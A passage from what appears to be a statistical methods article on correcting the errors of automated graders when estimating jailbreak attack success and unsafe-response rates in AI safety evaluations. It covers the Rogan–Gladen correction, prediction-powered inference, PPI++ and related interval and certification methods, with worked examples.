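| Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 0.79 | +1.6 |
| Refusal phrases | 96.7% | 0.69 | +1.9 |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 0.65 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale | 96.9% | 0.65 | 0.0 |
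| OpenAI Moderation | 92.3% | 0.21 | +1.0 |

Llama Guard 3 has the best kappa, but three other graders have raw rates closer to the true rate, including OpenAI Moderation, which has by far the worst kappa.

Kappa also depends on how common harm is in the labelled sample. The running example's grader, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, has a kappa of 0.80 if half the responses are harmful, but 0.43 if 5% are. Evaluators often add extra harmful responses to the labelled sample to measure sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues did so, and their kappa of 0.86 describes that enriched sample. If half of it was unsafe and the grader was equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, its sensitivity and specificity would both be 0.93. On a set with a true rate of 10%, that grader would have a kappa of about 0.69 and a raw rate of nearly 16%.

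Publishing the counts of hits, misses, false flags and correct passes would solve much of this without any extra labeling. In the running example, the grader made 15 false flags and 5 misses in a random 200, so readers can see that the raw rate is probably several points too high. They couldn't tell from "90% agreement" or "kappa 0.75" whether it was too high or too low.

### False findings in comparisons

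Comparisons between models are safe from the grader's bias only if its error rates are the same on both. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 25%, and the grader catches 90% of true positives on both, but its false-positive rate is 10% on one and 14% on the other, perhaps because the second model writes longer refusals. The expected raw rates are 30% and 33%, and kappa is a respectable 0.75 and 0.69. With 2,000 responses per model, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level will show a significant difference about half the time. With 20,000 responses each, it will do so nearly every time, because a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect the gap caused by the grader's bias.

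Arawjo measured this risk by simulation. Each scenario compared groups with no true difference, so a valid test should report a difference 5% of the time. Arawjo varied the grader's bias and random noise, ran each scenario 200 times, and recorded how well the grader agreed with human labels and how often tests on the raw scores found a false difference.

On five-point rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. Their rate returned to the nominal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This held for a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and for other common agreement statistics. On continuous scores, the risk of a false finding rose steadily with the correlation between grader and human scores.

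This is probably because random noise and bias affect agreement differently. If a grader adds 0.2 points to every response from one group and its scores are also very noisy, agreement is low and the 0.2 points are hard to detect. Removing the noise raises agreement and shrinks the standard error, so the 0.2 points now show up in the test as a real difference. Correlation is even less informative, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

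Results were better for yes-or-no verdicts, which most safety graders give. Higher kappa meant fewer false positives, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate was still about 37%. Percent agreement was less reliable, because the same percentage could occur when a false positive was unlikely or almost certain. The 37% figure depends on the deliberately severe biases that Arawjo simulated, and it does not estimate how many published comparisons are wrong. When the grader was unbiased, the false-positive rate stayed at 5% at every level of agreement.

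Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six language models scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their average score served as the grade. These grades had "substantial" agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.66) with the scores of two trained raters on 30 essays per topic. A test on the raw grades found a difference between topics, with a p-value of 0.0002 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the topics did not differ). The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

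Safety comparisons can have the same problem. Chu and colleagues note that text carried over from a jailbreak prompt can mislead a grader, so its errors may well differ between attacks. Zhou and colleagues computed kappa separately for each language, getting 0.92 for English and 0.82 for Chinese. Unsafe responses increased significantly only for GPT-4o-mini, from 7.6% with the original English requests to 13.5% with the Chinese translations. On 55 labelled Chinese responses, a kappa of 0.82 means roughly three to five disagreements. Grader error could explain much of the increase if most of these were false flags, but the true increase may be larger if most were misses.

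Arawjo concludes that researchers should correct for grader bias however high the agreement is, but still recommends using agreement to choose a grader, aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61 and dropping any grader below 0.41. These recommendations are compatible because an evaluator can estimate a steady bias and subtract it, whereas a grader whose verdicts have little to do with the human labels adds almost no information. Evaluators should estimate the grader's errors with different labels from the ones they used to choose or adjust it. If they rewrite the grader's prompt after reading its disagreements with the human labels, the grader will do better on those responses than on the rest.

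### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends confidence intervals, as Arawjo notes. A companion NIST document leaves the choice of statistical method to the evaluator. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and grader errors bias both figures.

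The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July 2026, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that scores 83 out of 100, with an interval of 74% to 89%. That interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of test questions and assumes the grading is correct. The institute separately warns that a language model used to count refusals may skew the count in one direction. It recommends human spot checks and asks evaluators to disclose how, and how much, people audited the grader. Spot checks can correct the grades of the responses people read, but the same kinds of errors in the other responses still affect the reported rate unless the evaluator adjusts it.

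The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which both countries belong, goes a little further. According to the guide, evaluators should validate a language-model grader against human judgments on a representative sample, and "may also consider" agreement statistics and prediction-powered inference. But it mainly covers capability tests and excludes red teaming and refusal testing.

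None of these recommendations requires the interval to account for the grader's error. In the running example, where the true rate is 25%, an evaluator could publish the raw rate of 30% with an interval of 28% to 32%, disclose 90% agreement on 200 randomly chosen responses, and still follow every recommendation.

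## Correcting the rate with the grader's measured error rates

Medical screening tests miss some cases and flag some healthy people, but epidemiologists still use them to estimate how common a disease is. They measure the test's sensitivity and specificity on people whose condition they know, then use those measurements to correct the share of positive results. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the uncorrected share is a bad estimate of prevalence. Researchers who apply this method to language-model evaluation treat the grader as a diagnostic test for harm.

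### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The bias equation gives the raw rate that a grader should produce at each true rate: p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J is q0 + q1 − 1. Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ̂ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

The numerator is the raw rate minus the false-positive rate. Dividing by J then undoes the shrinking of differences that grader errors cause.

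In the running example, people labelled 200 of the 2,000 responses, which leaves 1,800 with only a grader verdict. The grader flagged 540 of these, or 30%. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, so the corrected estimate is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.80, or 25%.

The correction is larger when the raw rate is far from the crossover, where misses and false flags cancel. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same criticism. The model's sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8% put the crossover at about 20%. The formula keeps a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a rate of 5% to 2.1%. In the study, pairs of AI reviewers had raw rates of around 20%, and the correction changed them by less than a percentage point. Pairs that included a human reviewer had rates of 5% to 8%, and the correction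 changed those the most.

The estimator assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled responses as on the rest, but harm can be more common in one group than in the other. An evaluator can therefore add harmful responses to the labelled sample to measure sensitivity more precisely, provided that they are no easier or harder to grade than other harmful responses. The grader's sensitivity and specificity may differ for other models or attacks.

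The method also works for verdicts with more than two categories, such as failed, partially successful and successful. The evaluator replaces the two error rates with a table of how often the grader gives each verdict to items in each true category, then inverts that table as a matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-category scale with 1,000 items and 200 labels. The grader put an average of 312 items in a category that truly held 250, and the correction brought this down to 265. But the corrected count varied about five times as much between runs, because the 200 labels had to cover six categories.

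### The variance, term by term

The estimate combines three measured numbers, each with its own sampling error. The delta method, a standard approximation, finds how much a small error in each one moves the result. Taking derivatives of the estimator gives these effects:

- an error in p moves the estimate by 1/J times as much;
- an error in q0 moves it by (1 − θ)/J times as much;
- an error in q1 moves it by −θ/J times as much.

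In the running example, overstating the specificity by one point raises the estimate by 0.94 points, while overstating the sensitivity by one point lowers it by only 0.31. The difference grows as harm gets rarer. At a true rate of 5%, an error in the specificity shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

If the three errors are independent, the variance of the estimate is the sum of the three variances, each multiplied by the square of its effect. Let n be the number of responses with only a grader verdict, m0 the number of harmless labelled responses and m1 the number of harmful ones. Then

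Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

The first term is noise in the raw rate, the second is noise in the specificity and the third is noise in the sensitivity. In the running example they are:

| Source of noise | Calculation | Value | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.21/1,800 | 0.00012 | 21% |
| Specificity | 0.75² × 0.09/150 | 0.00034 | 60% |
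| Sensitivity | 0.25² × 0.09/50 | 0.00011 | 20% |

The sum is 0.00057. Dividing it by J² (0.64) gives 0.00089, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.0 points. The 95% interval is 25% plus or minus 5.8 points, or about 19% to 31%.

Four fifths of the variance comes from the 200 labels, so having the grader score a million more responses would reduce the standard error only to about 2.7 points. The calculation assumes independent responses. If the labels came in groups of five per request, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3 for grader errors, the evaluator should divide m0 and m1 by 2.2 to get effective sample sizes. The interval would then widen to about 17% to 33%, before allowing for clustering in the raw rate.

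### What a weak grader costs

A less accurate grader widens the interval in two ways. Its measured error rates are noisier, because q(1 − q) grows as q falls from 1 towards one half, and its J is smaller, so dividing by J² magnifies all the noise more. The table below keeps the true rate at 25% and the 200 labels split into 150 and 50. The last column gives the number of randomly sampled responses that would need labels to narrow the interval to plus or minus three points if the grader could score unlimited responses.

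| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Standard error, in points | 95% interval | Labels for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 21% to 29% | 250 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 19% to 31% | 600 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 15% to 35% | 1,900 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 8% to 42% | 5,600 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 18.3 | 0% to 61% | 25,600 |

People could reach the same precision without a grader by reading about 800 responses, so the correction is a poor use of labels for the last three graders. Improving the grader first from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the number of labels needed by more than half.

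The estimator divides by J, so it is undefined when J = 0, where the grader is no better than chance. When J is close to zero, small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the estimate.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader of this kind, which monitored customer-transaction agents and had a sensitivity of about 0.2. It flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper argues that such a grader's raw rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels. That is too strong if the sensitivity is known. With a sensitivity of exactly 0.2, no flags in 300 independent responses would bound the raw rate at about 1% and so the true rate at about 5%. But the 0.2 was the share of failure *patterns* that the grader caught, while the raw rate was the share of conversation turns it flagged. A grader could catch one pattern in five and still miss nearly every harmful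 turn if the patterns it misses are the common ones. The evaluator therefore has to measure sensitivity on the same unit as the rate.

### Estimates below 0 or above 100%

The formula can produce impossible rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions for a valid result. The measured sensitivity must exceed the measured false-positive rate, and the raw rate must lie between the two or equal one of them. A raw rate below the false-positive rate gives a negative estimate, and one above the sensitivity gives an estimate over 100%.

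Sampling error alone can make the estimate negative. Suppose the running example's grader has a true false-positive rate of 7%, not the 10% estimated from the labelled sample, and a model gives harmful responses 1% of the time. The grader would flag about 7.8% of the model's responses, and the estimate would be (0.078 − 0.10)/0.80, or −2.7%. Safety evaluators will run into this often, since good models have true rates near zero.

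The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with 0% and an estimate above 100% with 100%. Flor and colleagues had to do this for 4% of the estimates in their simulations, which drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%. The share would be higher if most true rates were close to zero.

An estimate far outside the 0–100% range suggests that the grader's measured error rates may not apply. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, describes out-of-range estimates as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. In an extreme case, the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, correcting the published 18.65% with the grader's measured error rates gives −42%. Replacing that with zero would suggest that the jailbreaks never worked. Flor and colleagues advise against correcting the rate in such cases until someone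 has found out whether the error rates apply.

### An interval for small labelled samples

The delta-method interval has the same weakness as the Wald interval, because it estimates the noise from the observed error rates. Suppose people label only 40 of the 2,000 responses, 10 harmful and 30 harmless, and the grader gets all 40 right. The sensitivity and specificity terms in the variance are then zero. If the grader flags 490 of the other 1,960 responses, the interval runs from 23.1% to 26.9%.

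Lang and Reiczigel published a better interval in 2014, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders. It starts by adding imaginary verdicts to the counts. The evaluator adds one right and one wrong verdict to the harmful labels and does the same for the harmless labels. The raw rate gets about two extra flagged responses and two extra unflagged ones (z²/2 of each, or 1.92 for 95% confidence). The evaluator then recomputes the estimate and its standard error from the adjusted counts. Finally, the centre of the interval moves by

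2z²·[ θ·q1(1 − q1)/m1 − (1 − θ)·q0(1 − q0)/m0 ],

with every quantity taken from the adjusted counts. Any part of the interval below 0 or above 100% is cut off.

| Case | Delta-method interval | Lang–Reiczigel interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, 200 labels | 19.2% to 30.8% | 19.0% to 31.2% |
| 40 labels, no grader errors | 23.1% to 26.9% | 18.4% to 32.5% |

The adjustment barely changes the interval in the running example, but it makes the interval nearly four times as wide when the labelled sample contains no errors. For the very safe model with the estimate of −2.7%, the adjusted interval runs from 0 to about 2.8%, which includes the true rate of 1%. An evaluator could publish that upper limit even though the estimate is impossible because a rate can't be negative.

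Flor and colleagues tested this interval on about a million simulated datasets, with sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 100%. Its coverage was close to 95% or slightly above. Four older intervals had coverage well below 95%. Three are calculated as if the measured sensitivity and specificity were exact, a mistake that would narrow the running example's interval to 22.4%–27.6%. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's, accounts for errors in these rates but uses a normal approximation.

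A Bayesian method did slightly better still. It assumes that every true rate is equally likely before seeing the data, and represents the sensitivity and specificity as beta distributions based on the labels. It then samples combinations of all three values that fit the data. The estimate always stays between 0 and 100%, and the intervals were a little shorter than Lang and Reiczigel's at about the same coverage.

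Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, using 1,000 test items and 200 labels split evenly between the two classes. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, with 10,000 runs for each. At every rate, the Lang–Reiczigel interval covered the true value close to 95% of the time, but the intervals were wide. At a true rate of 25%, the variance formula gives an interval of about plus or minus 13 points. But the raw rate would average 45%, and the corrected estimate would average only about 0.4 points from the true rate.

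### When the correction makes things worse

The correction removes bias but adds noise, so it can move an estimate further from the truth. If the running example's true rate were 45%, close to the grader's crossover of 50%, the raw rate would be only one point too high on average. Its typical error, counting both bias and sampling noise, would be about 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 points for the corrected rate. But the evaluator could not know this without the labels.

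Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off with real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They estimated the win rates of six models over 100 random splits of the votes, each time using 10% of the votes to measure each grader's errors. The table shows the share of splits in which the estimates put all six models in the right order.

| Grader | Votes used as labels | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
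|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw rates already ranked the models well, and correcting them with too few labels made the ranking worse. The correction helped when 40% of the votes were used as labels. These graders are old, and a better one would more often rank models well without correction, so correcting its rates with a small labelled sample would more often make the ranking worse.

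Published studies differ in whether they put the raw or the corrected rate first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives corrected rates throughout and lists the raw ones beside them in an appendix. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, presents an uncorrected total as a main result, combining violations that software can verify with those that only a grader flagged. It gives the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the result depends on an assumption. Publishing both rates is sensible, but the paper's own audit suggests that the uncorrected total is too high because the grader flags too much.

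### Splitting the labels between harmful and harmless responses

The noise from specificity and the noise from sensitivity are rarely equal, so an evaluator with a fixed number of labels can narrow the interval by choosing how many of each kind to collect. The variance is smallest when

m0/m1 = ((1 − θ)/θ)·√( q0(1 − q0) / (q1(1 − q1)) ).

Since θ, q0 and q1 are unknown at this point, Lee and colleagues propose a rule that uses a small pilot. People first label ten harmful and ten harmless responses. The evaluator estimates both error rates from these, adding one right and one wrong verdict to each group, and then sets

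m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√( (1 − q0)/(1 − q1) ).

This replaces the true rate with the raw rate and assumes that q0 and q1 are close to 1. In the simulations, the rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

For the running example, the rule would give 140 harmless and 60 harmful labels if the pilot's error rates were accurate. The standard error would be 3.0 points, compared with 3.3 for an equal split. A random sample, with about 150 harmless and 50 harmful labels, also gives 3.0. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the best split matches the natural proportions, so the rule is no better than random sampling.

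The rule helps more when the two error rates differ. For a grader with a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.80, it gives 107 harmless and 93 harmful labels, and the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 2.2. But a pilot of ten per group gives only a rough estimate of the ratio of error rates, because a grader that is equally accurate on both kinds could easily get ten out of ten on one and eight out of ten on the other.

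Sensitivity is also hard to measure in practice because nobody knows which responses are harmful until people have read them. If evaluators look for harmful responses mainly among those the grader flagged, they will overestimate its sensitivity unless they reweight the results.

### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to show only that a model's failure rate is below a limit, such as a threshold for release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses the same error rates. The test starts by assuming that the true rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the grader's results would be unlikely in that case.

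Instead of correcting the raw rate, the test converts the limit. If the limit on the true rate is α, a model exactly at the limit should have a raw rate of

α′ = (1 − q0) + J·α.

The model passes if its raw rate is below α′ by a margin that allows for noise:

p < α′ − 1.645·√( α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − α)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 )

The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of certifying a model whose rate is exactly at the limit α. The three terms are the same as before, except that α replaces the estimated rate.

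Suppose the limit in the running example is 35%. A model at that limit would have a raw rate of 38%. The margin is 4.0 points, so the model passes if the grader flags less than 34.0% of its responses. The grader flagged 30%, so the model passes. The lowest limit it could meet is about 30%, five points above its true rate.

Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of false certification is at most 5% plus an error term that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. With few harmful labels, the risk could therefore be well above 5%, so the theorem is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. The test also uses the observed error rates without adjustment, so the margin is too small when the labelled sample happens to contain no grader errors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision when labelled samples are very small or failures are rare,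 and they suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases. Failures are often rare in safety testing, so an evaluator should probably use those bounds before relying on a certificate. They also warn against using the same labels to choose the grader and run the test.

An "oracle" version of the method, which uses the grader's true error rates, certifies safe models more often at the same risk, and no practical method matched it in the paper's experiments. In the running example, knowing the error rates exactly would cut the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.4, so more than half of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about those rates.

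Prediction-powered inference usually certified more safe models than Feng and colleagues' own test did. They accept this loss of power because their method shows why a grader is or isn't good enough, which helps in choosing a better one. That is a reasonable argument for reporting sensitivity and specificity, but a developer can report both and still use the more powerful test for the certification decision.

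### Fitting the true rate and the error rates together

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the 200 labels only to measure the grader's error rates. If people labelled a random sample, the share they found harmful (50 of 200) is also an estimate of the true rate, which the estimator does not use.

Maximum likelihood uses everything at once. It looks for the values of θ, q0 and q1 that make the observed counts most probable. For the running example, that means maximising

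45·ln(θq1) + 5·ln(θ(1 − q1)) + 15·ln((1 − θ)(1 − q0)) + 135·ln((1 − θ)q0) + 540·ln(p) + 1,260·ln(1 − p),

where p depends on the three unknowns through the bias equation. The first four terms come from the labelled responses and the last two from the 1,800 others. The best fit is again a true rate of 25% and error rates of 10%.

The estimate is the same here, but more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives its variance for large samples. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the running example, compared with 3.0 for Rogan–Gladen, which narrows the interval to about 21%–29%. Averaging the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the human labels' own estimate, weighting each by its precision, would give the same standard error. The gain disappears if the labelled sample contains extra harmful responses, because its share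 of harm can't then be used to estimate the true rate. In that case the plain fit would be biased, while Rogan–Gladen would still work.

With few labels, the fit can produce implausible error rates. For example, if the labelled sample happens to contain too many harmful responses, the raw rate on the other responses will be lower than the labelled sample predicts. The fit closes part of this gap by lowering the grader's estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate below their values on the labelled sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this with constrained maximum likelihood, which keeps each error rate within a plausible range.

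The evaluator calculates the ranges from the labels. The range for sensitivity is the middle 75% of the beta distribution Beta(x + 1, m1 − x + 1), where x is the number of harmful responses the grader caught. The range for the false-positive rate is calculated the same way. In the running example, sensitivity can be between about 83% and 93%, and the false-positive rate between about 8% and 13%. The best fit lies inside these ranges, so they would not change it. They affect the result only when the two sets of responses disagree.

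A 75% range leaves out the true value about a quarter of the time, and the estimate can then be biased. Shen and colleagues accept this because constraining the fit to the range reduces variance, and their measure of accuracy, mean squared error, is the variance plus the square of the bias. They analysed the trade-off for the simpler case where the evaluator fixes both error rates at guessed values. With few labels, the drop in variance outweighs the bias from a slightly wrong guess. As the samples grow, the variance of the unconstrained fit keeps falling while the bias from the guess remains, so the unconstrained fit eventually becomes more accurate. When harm is rare, a wrong guess about the false-positive rate makes the estimate far worse than a wrong guess about sensitivity, for the same reason that specificity dominates the Rogan–Gladen variance.

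Shen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often an older chat model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe responses. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of two leading methods without such limits, PPI++ (a weighted form of prediction-powered inference) and an estimator that Chen and colleagues proved equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues left Rogan–Gladen out of the main comparison because it was one of the weaker methods.

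Another version sorts responses into three groups by the grader's confidence and fits separate error rates in each. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and 30% on the unsafe responses, relative to the strongest competing method. The largest gains came with the fewest labels. Since mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 220 labels instead of 200, and a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 285.

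These best results describe the accuracy of the estimate, not the coverage of an interval around it. Shen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover ranges estimated from the same labels as the fit, so an evaluator who wants to publish an interval from this method should first check its coverage by simulation.

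## Correcting the rate with the grader's average error on a random sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction measures how often the grader misses harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones. An evaluator who only wants the attack success rate doesn't need these two numbers, because the raw rate differs from the true rate by the grader's mean error, which people can measure directly by labelling a random sample of the responses. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the mean error this way and subtracts it from the raw rate. It makes no assumption about how the grader errs. The grader may do worse on one attack than on another, or mistake long refusals for compliance, but a random sample will contain such cases in roughly the same proportion as the full set of responses.

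### The estimator and its variance

Let F be 1 if the grader flags a response and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if people call the response harmful and 0 if they don't. The grader's error on a response is F − Y, which is 1 for a false flag, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct verdict. With n responses that have only a verdict and m responses that also have a human label, the estimator is

θ̂ = (average of F over the n) − (average of F − Y over the m).

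In the running example, the grader flagged 540 of the 1,800 unlabelled responses, or 30%. On the 200 labelled responses, it made 15 false flags and 5 misses, so its mean error is (15 − 5)/200, or 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30% − 5%, or 25%.

The estimator is unbiased if the labelled responses are a random draw from the same pool as the others. The first average then has an expected value of p and the second has an expected value of p − θ, so

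E[θ̂] = p − (p − θ) = θ.

This proof does not use the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The corrected estimate would be unbiased, though noisy, even if the grader flagged responses by coin toss.

The two averages come from different responses, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + Var(F − Y)/m.

The grader erred on 20 of the 200 labelled responses, so the average of (F − Y)² is 0.10, and the variance of the error is 0.10 − 0.05², or 0.0975. The variance of the corrected rate is 0.21/1,800 + 0.0975/200, or 0.00060, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of about 20% to 30%. An estimate from the 200 human labels alone has a standard error of 3.1 points, because the labels have a higher variance (0.1875) than the grader's errors.

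### Fifty years of the same formula

The method is much older than its name. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), a study of errors in the US farm survey, credits Irwin Bross with first showing, in 1954, that misclassified data can seriously bias ordinary estimates. In 1970, Aaron Tenenbein proposed a remedy called double sampling, in which a cheap, fallible device classifies a large sample and an accurate, expensive one classifies a random part of it. *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) applied this to Norwegian employment figures. The fallible device was a set of government registers, which covered the whole population but were slow to update, and the accurate one was a quarterly interview survey.

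Survey statisticians published this correction in 1976 as the difference estimator. The estimator averages the predictions over the whole population, then adds the average of truth minus prediction in a random sample. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics (2026)* starts from this formula and notes that it is unbiased however poor the predictions are. A later version, the generalized regression estimator, multiplies the predictions by a regression coefficient. In the 1990s, statisticians working on missing data developed closely related estimators, which treat each unlabelled response as having a missing label.

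*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its present name, PPI, and brought it to machine learning. It allows predictions from any machine-learning system that is independent of the data, and extends the approach to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) argues that papers on PPI have not fully acknowledged the earlier work they build on. Mozer is right that the formula for a simple rate is not new, though the 2023 paper does say that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator.

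The older literature is useful here because it makes evaluators say which rate they are estimating. The standard error of 2.5 points treats the 2,000 responses as a sample of what the model might produce. Someone who only wants the rate in these particular 2,000 knows exactly how many the grader flagged, so the only noise left is in the mean error. For that case Mozer gives the variance

(1 − m/N)·Var(F − Y)/m,

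where N is the total of 2,000. The standard error falls to 2.1 points. Readers of a published attack success rate usually want to know how the model would behave on similar requests, and for them the wider interval is the right one.

### Giving the grader a weight

Subtracting the whole mean error is not the most precise correction. Suppose the random sample in the running example happens to contain 68 flagged responses instead of 60, and people label 51 of them harmful, along with 5 of the 132 unflagged ones. The human labels alone give a rate of 56/200, or 28%. The grader's mean error is (17 − 5)/200, or six points, so PPI gives 24%.

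The human labels give too high a rate because the grader flagged 34% of the sample but only 30% of the rest of the pool. PPI subtracts the full four-point difference, which overcorrects. About a quarter of flagged responses are harmless and a few unflagged ones are harmful, so the four extra points of flagged responses raise the sample's harm rate by only about three points.

To see what a better correction would be, write the estimator as the human labels' own rate plus an adjustment:

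θ̂ = Ȳ + λ·(F̄ₙ − F̄ₘ)

Here Ȳ is the share of labelled responses that people call harmful, F̄ₙ is the share of unlabelled responses that the grader flags, and F̄ₘ is the share of labelled responses that it flags. Setting the weight λ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. Any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, because F̄ₙ and F̄ₘ have the same expected value. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) chooses the weight that minimises the variance.

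Let C be the covariance between label and verdict, which is the share of responses that are both harmful and flagged, minus the product of the two separate shares. In the running example it is 0.225 − 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.15. The variance of the estimate is

[θ(1 − θ) − 2λC + λ²·p(1 − p)]/m + λ²·p(1 − p)/n.

Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = C / [(1 + m/n)·p(1 − p)]

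For the running example this is 0.15/(1.11 × 0.21), or about 0.64. Putting 0.64 into the variance formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval of about 21% to 29%. In the sample with too many flagged responses, PPI++ subtracts 2.6 of the four points and gives 25.4%.

The weight matters more when harm is rare. The variance is a parabola in λ with its lowest point at λ*, so PPI (λ = 1) has a lower variance than the human labels alone (λ = 0) only if λ* is above one half. At a true rate of 5%, the example's grader has a λ* of 0.28 because most of the responses it flags are harmless. With the same 200 labels, PPI has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the human labels alone and 1.4 for PPI++.

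PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight that shrinks towards zero as they become less informative. In large samples, its estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone. It saves more labels when the verdicts correlate more closely with the human labels.

### The same estimate as a weighted average

For yes-or-no verdicts there is a simpler way to get the PPI++ estimate. The evaluator works out what share of the flagged responses people call harmful, does the same for the unflagged ones, and averages the two shares in proportion to the sizes of the groups in the whole pool. In the running example people called 45 of 60 flagged responses harmful, or 75%, and 5 of 140 unflagged ones, or 3.6%. The grader flagged 30% of all 2,000 responses, so the estimate is

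0.30 × 75% + 0.70 × 3.6% = 25%.

Swensen used this formula for the Norwegian registers and credits Tenenbein with showing that it is the maximum likelihood estimate. The formula gives 25.4% for the sample with too many flagged responses, the same as PPI++. Unlike PPI and Rogan–Gladen, it cannot produce a rate below 0% or above 100%, because it averages two shares that are each between 0% and 100%.

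The two methods agree because the best weight depends on the difference between the shares of flagged and unflagged responses that are harmful. These shares are 75% and 3.6%, a difference of 0.714. Multiplying this by n/(n + m), or 0.9, gives the PPI++ weight of 0.64.

Chen and colleagues use influence functions to prove that no other method can do better in large samples without further assumptions. In a large sample, the error of an estimator like these is close to an average of small contributions, one from each response. The influence function is the rule that sets each contribution. The standard error is smaller when the contributions vary less, and the efficient influence function is the rule that makes them vary least.

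For this problem, the efficient rule starts with the chance that a response with the given verdict is harmful (75% or 3.6%) and subtracts the true rate. If the response has a human label, the rule adds the label minus that chance, multiplied by ten because only one response in ten has a label. When the evaluator estimates the two chances from the same labels, these differences sum to zero within each verdict group, which leaves the weighted average of the two chances. PPI++, maximum likelihood and the efficient estimator are therefore equivalent in large samples when both labels and verdicts are yes-or-no.

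That equivalence does not hold for graders that give scores. PPI++ multiplies every score by the same weight, which suits a straight-line relationship between score and harm. The relationship is always a straight line when there are only two verdicts, but it may not be when there are five scores. For example, people might label almost none of the responses scored 1, 2 or 3 as harmful, and nearly all of those scored 4 or 5. The efficient estimator instead uses the average human label at each score.

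Chen and colleagues tested this with simulated graders that sorted responses into three categories, while the quality score being estimated was continuous. As the relationship between category and score became less linear, all the corrected estimates kept their coverage, but estimating a separate average for each category gave shorter intervals than PPI++. An evaluator with a 1–5 grader should therefore keep the scores instead of reducing them to a yes-or-no verdict, provided there are enough human labels at each score to estimate its average.

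### Why PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen

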